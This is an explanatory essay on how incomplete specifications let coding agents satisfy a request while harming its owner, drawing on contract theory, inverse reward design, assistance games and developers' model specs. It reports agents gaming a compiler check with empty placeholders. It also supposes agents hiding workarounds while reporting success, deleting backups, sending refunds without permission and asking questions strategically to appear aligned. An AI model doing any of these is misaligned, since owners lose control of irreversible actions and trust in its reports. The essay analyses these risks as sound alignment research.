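Specification and checking overlap most when a requirement is particular to one user, such as a rule for refunds or inactive accounts. The hard part of checking such a rule is knowing what it should be. Once the owner decides that, a computer can run the tests in seconds.

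### Where checking binds alone

Some requirements are easy to state but hard to check. A company can write "no customer may see another customer's orders" once and apply it to every program it owns. But any change to a program could break the rule, so somebody has to check it again every time. As agents write more code, requirements like this take more work to check but no more work to specify.

Security is the clearest case, because a flaw can survive even when everyone knows what the shop wants. A customer's orders might be exposed to someone else through a web address, an exported report, a backup or an error message, and an attacker needs only one of these. Formal proof can do some of the checking when the requirement is narrow. Lahiri reports that one system turned written descriptions of 20 standard network formats into programs that read incoming data, with proofs that they handle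 memory safely. But these proofs do not cover a page that shows the wrong person's order, and somebody still has to decide which employees may see which records.

A program can also be too slow even when its output is exactly right. For example, it could sort a list by trying every possible arrangement until it found one in order. This meets the full sorting requirement, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and at a billion a second the program could take 77 years. The user can easily specify that sorting a million records must take less than a second. Testing whether the program meets that limit on a busy day requires realistic data, suitable machines and time. More computing power can ease this constraint without taking up much human attention.

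Everybody wants maintainable code, which the next programmer can change safely, but no test at merge time can show how hard an unknown future change will be. In the research that He and colleagues cite, some studies found that AI-written code brought more complexity and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), while a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers extended code written with AI help. Their own search for follow-up fixes covered at most 14 days after a merge, which is too short to show what happens when a tax rule changes two years later.

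## What incomplete specifications imply for AI alignment

The shop owner wants software that is secure, fast and easy to change, but she rarely says so in her requests. An agent can therefore do what she asked and still leave her worse off. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, study a more general form of this problem, in which a capable system pursues an objective that omits part of what people value. Such an omission can do more harm when the system can do more without supervision.

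Missing constraints are especially hard to notice because the resulting work looks finished. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on complete requests and on requests whose goal, context or constraints are missing or ambiguous. When constraints were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73 points. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information, so a user who leaves out the goal is likely to find out.

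### Contracts and their unwritten terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train some AI systems. A complete contract would settle what happens in every circumstance, but people can rarely write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves conditions unstated. The parties don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas.

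Most of the reasons they give for such gaps also apply to requests for software.

| Why contracts are incomplete | The same problem in a software request |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every case | The owner forgets that some inactive accounts hold gift cards |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | She could list every exception but has only ten minutes |
| A court could not verify the term | No test can show that code will be easy to change in two years |
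| The parties expect to renegotiate | She wants to see a first version before she decides |

Incomplete contracts between people work because shared norms and laws fill many of the gaps. A worker paid per box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for each box, with no penalty for breakage, has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult outside norms in this way.

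Language models have made part of this easier since 2018, because their training data includes a great deal of text about vases and other people's property. But norms can conflict. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, the worker should perhaps break the vase. Unlike the worker, a coding agent also cannot lose wages or its reputation with other employers.

The economics of contracts also suggests that better measurement of one goal can make the overall result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores. Teachers who earn more when scores rise may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a coding agent trained mainly to pass tests may learn to neglect qualities that tests cannot measure.

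### When optimization makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimizing an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

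The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of the four has a score. The total value is the sum of the scores, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

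Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two scores start at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when all four scores are 5. But the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, so it continues until those two scores reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

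The loss is small here because the neglected scores stop at zero. For an example without that floor, suppose the shop owner has $10,000 and asks an agent to maximize sales through advertising. If it spends *a* thousand dollars, the sales are worth 4√*a* thousand to her. She also cares about the money she has left, which the request doesn't mention, so the true value in thousands of dollars is

4√*a* + (10 − *a*).

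| Spent on advertising | Value of sales (the stated objective) | Money left | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 16 | 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | −90 | −50 |
| 400 | 80 | −390 | −310 |

The first $4,000 of advertising leaves her better off. After that, each extra dollar brings in less than a dollar of sales, but the agent borrows and keeps spending because sales still rise.

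The theorem depends on three main conditions:

- Trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the owner's bank refused to lend her more than $6,000, the agent would have to stop at $16,000 of advertising, and she would end up no worse off than she began.
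- The system must keep optimizing until it has raised its objective as far as it can.

Under these conditions, true value falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective mentions.

Most coding tasks don't meet the last condition, because the agent stops when the program works, and backups or restricted permissions often limit the damage. An agent that tries every night to reduce a company's hosting bill comes closer to meeting it. It might start by deleting unused files, then delete backups when no unused files are left.

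Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed the attributes, and it can rule out useful work. For example, the shop's agent could not buy advertising if it had to leave the owner's money untouched.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective as the world changes. The owner could ask for more advertising while an extra dollar of it is worth more to her than a dollar in the bank, and stop at $4,000. This guarantees an improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. Faster agents make the second condition harder to meet, so the limited human attention that slows code review is also a problem for alignment.

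### The stated objective as evidence

If an objective is bound to be incomplete, a system could treat it as evidence of what people want rather than as the definition of success. Alignment researchers had worked out the mathematics of this idea for simple cases years before Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval around it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer chooses an objective because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. They write the chance that she states a particular objective, given what she truly wants, as

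P(stated | true) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

Here *V* is the true value of what the system would do in those situations if it pursued the stated objective, and *β* measures how good she is at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule then turns this into an estimate of what she wants.

Suppose the shop owner wrote "delete inactive accounts" after trying the instruction on sample data without gift cards. The instruction would have worked equally well on that sample whether or not she wanted to protect customers' gift-card balances. *V* is therefore the same in both cases, and her wording is no evidence either way. If 90% of shop owners would object to destroying the balances, the agent should still put the chance that she would object at 90%, whereas a literal agent would act as though it were zero.

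Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose designer had considered only dirt, grass and a target. The robot had to cross maps that were 5% lava. It planned for the worst of the objectives that fit the designer's instructions, and in the simple versions of the task it reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when it relied on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains, which could mistake lava for the target.

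The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

Assistance games make such questions part of the problem itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff,

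R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*).

The payoff depends on the state of the world *s*, the actions of the human and the robot, and a parameter *θ* that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*, so the robot can gain by watching her, asking questions and accepting corrections. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask is a special case of this, with one question and one decision.

Larger cases are hard to compute. Early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer in small grid worlds, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ in a building game similar to Minecraft. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that full planning is still too slow to run while a robot is working, and solves the game exactly only when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026)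 gives efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best benchmark. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A deeper difficulty is the assumption that the human can see *θ* and that *θ* never changes. The checkout owner could not see that she needed protection from double charges, although an agent could work it out from the logs. The shop owner may have no preference about cancelled orders for an agent to find until she sees her list.

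An AI may also have to serve several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot in this position, where some of the people may exaggerate their wishes to get their way. A coding agent would face the same problem if a company's sales and finance departments disagreed about when to count an order. It could learn exactly what each department wants and still not know which definition to use.

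### What behaviour cannot reveal

An agent that learns from people's behaviour also has to allow for their mistakes. A developer who accepts every variable name an agent proposes may like the names, or may never have read them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour is not enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

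They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions. Her behaviour is

π = *p*(*R*).

An observer sees only π, and for any *R* there is some *p* that produces it. If the shop owner always sends parcels by courier rather than by post, at least three explanations fit:

- She prefers the courier and chooses what she prefers.
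- She prefers the post and always chooses what she likes least.
- She has no preference, and her planner picks the courier whatever she wants.

More observation doesn't help, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation. An agent that assumes nothing about her planner therefore cannot rule out a loss of at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual response would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The perverse explanation is barely longer than the sensible one, since it only reverses both her preferences and the way she acts on them. The explanation without preferences is among the shortest. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include her particular biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what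 she will pay for chocolate and for wine.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they give only informal reasons to think the realistic one is complex. Their result that simplicity cannot distinguish a set of preferences from its opposite does not depend on this step.

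Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building a small set of *normative assumptions* into AI systems to help them learn people's preferences. These are assumptions that go beyond simplicity. People must share some of them, because they judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. For example, a system could assume that people are roughly rational and then learn where they systematically go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one early attempt at this as promising.

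The owner could tell the agent that she prefers the courier, but speaking is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants. Her statement helps only if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is very plausible, and developers already make a similar one when they train models on people's ratings of answers. The result is therefore a weak reason to doubt ordinary requests to coding agents, but a stronger reason to doubt preferences that an agent infers from silence or routine approval, especially in companies that merge many changes without human review.

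### Knowing what someone wants and not doing it

An agent can fail its owner because it does not know what she wants, because it lacks the skill to build it, or because its training has led it to pursue something else. Better specifications address only the first problem. When an agent in SWE-Clar explained a requirement correctly and then built it wrongly, it may have lacked the skill or had a different aim.

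During the 2026 port of Bun, some agents used empty placeholders to satisfy the Rust compiler. These look more like the result of a different aim than of an incomplete specification. A more careful instruction would have forbidden them, but the agents had the old program in front of them and hardly needed to be told that its functions shouldn't be empty. Sumner's rule against workarounds that needed a long comment suggests that the agents behind them had at least noticed a problem. They were gaming the check rather than deceiving him, since a comment makes the workaround visible. An agent that hid the workaround and reported success would be harder to catch.

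Training can produce such behaviour by rewarding a means to a goal as if it were the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a system earns 100 points for each success, but about 1,000 steps of routine work always follow, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the developers also award 5 points for every step spent at a halfway stage, the system earns far more by staying there than by finishing. Passing a test is a halfway stage towards useful software, so rewarding it heavily carries a similar risk.

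The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, and that training can also teach behaviour that contradicts the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test scenarios OpenAI has published to measure how well its models follow the text.

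Asking for clarification does not prove that a system has good intentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might one day reveal how well its aims match people's, because a badly aligned system loses more when it is corrected. They add that counting its questions would not be enough, because a strategic system could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with its users.

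### Acting without permission

An agent that reads requests less literally may instead do things that nobody authorized. Suppose the agent repairing the checkout discovers that 300 customers paid twice. It can be nearly certain that the owner wants to refund them. Even if it is right, she asked only for a repair, so it isn't authorized to send the money. She may want to check the list, talk to her bank or wait until her account can cover the refunds.

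Economists ask who should have the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In the theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize, that right should go to the party whose unspecified decisions affect the joint result most. Under this rule, a coding agent might choose its own algorithm but leave decisions about refunds to the owner.

Inferred limits are usually safer than inferred permissions. If the agent wrongly infers that the owner wants to keep accounts with gift cards, she can delete those few accounts later, but if it wrongly infers that she wants refunds sent today, she may not be able to get the money back. Too many inferred limits also cause harm. An agent that refused to touch the payment code because she hadn't mentioned it could not repair the checkout. Current agents seem to need more restraint, at least with vague requests. Given such requests, the agents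 that Ji and colleagues tested often did more than the task required.

### The developers' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to look beyond the literal request and to stay within what the user has authorized. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher one. Where nobody has stated a preference, it uses defaults, which OpenAI describes as best guesses that people can override. A user can change the tone of an answer by implication, but has to ask explicitly for the model to depart from its default of objectivity.

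In rules dating from September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare an agent to a consultant working under a scope-of-work agreement. The agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement about permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones. When agreement is implicit, the agent has to use judgement to infer what the user would agree to. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises, such as the shop owner's belief that her last-login column shows who is inactive.

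Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to stay within what it has been asked and authorized to do. In the case of the 300 double charges, both documents suggest that the AI should repair the checkout, report the charges and let the owner decide about refunds.

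The companies differ more in what they want a model to rely on when its instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read and debate. It says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, and explains what values it hopes Claude will hold and why.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer. They worry that a model with its own long-term goals could conclude that it has to undermine human oversight for the greater good. A model that only carries out the day's instructions would have less reason to do so, but it would still have to interpret those instructions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses the February 2025 version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees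 that a system of rules needs models to follow the spirit of each rule, and that language models are good at working out what people mean. He doubts that this will be enough once much more capable systems start to reason from the spirit of a rule to conclusions that its authors never intended.

OpenAI also expects ambiguity to cause more serious problems as models become more capable and act more independently. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but cannot by itself settle which trade-offs people should accept. The Model Spec's rules for handling incomplete instructions are also incomplete. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps.
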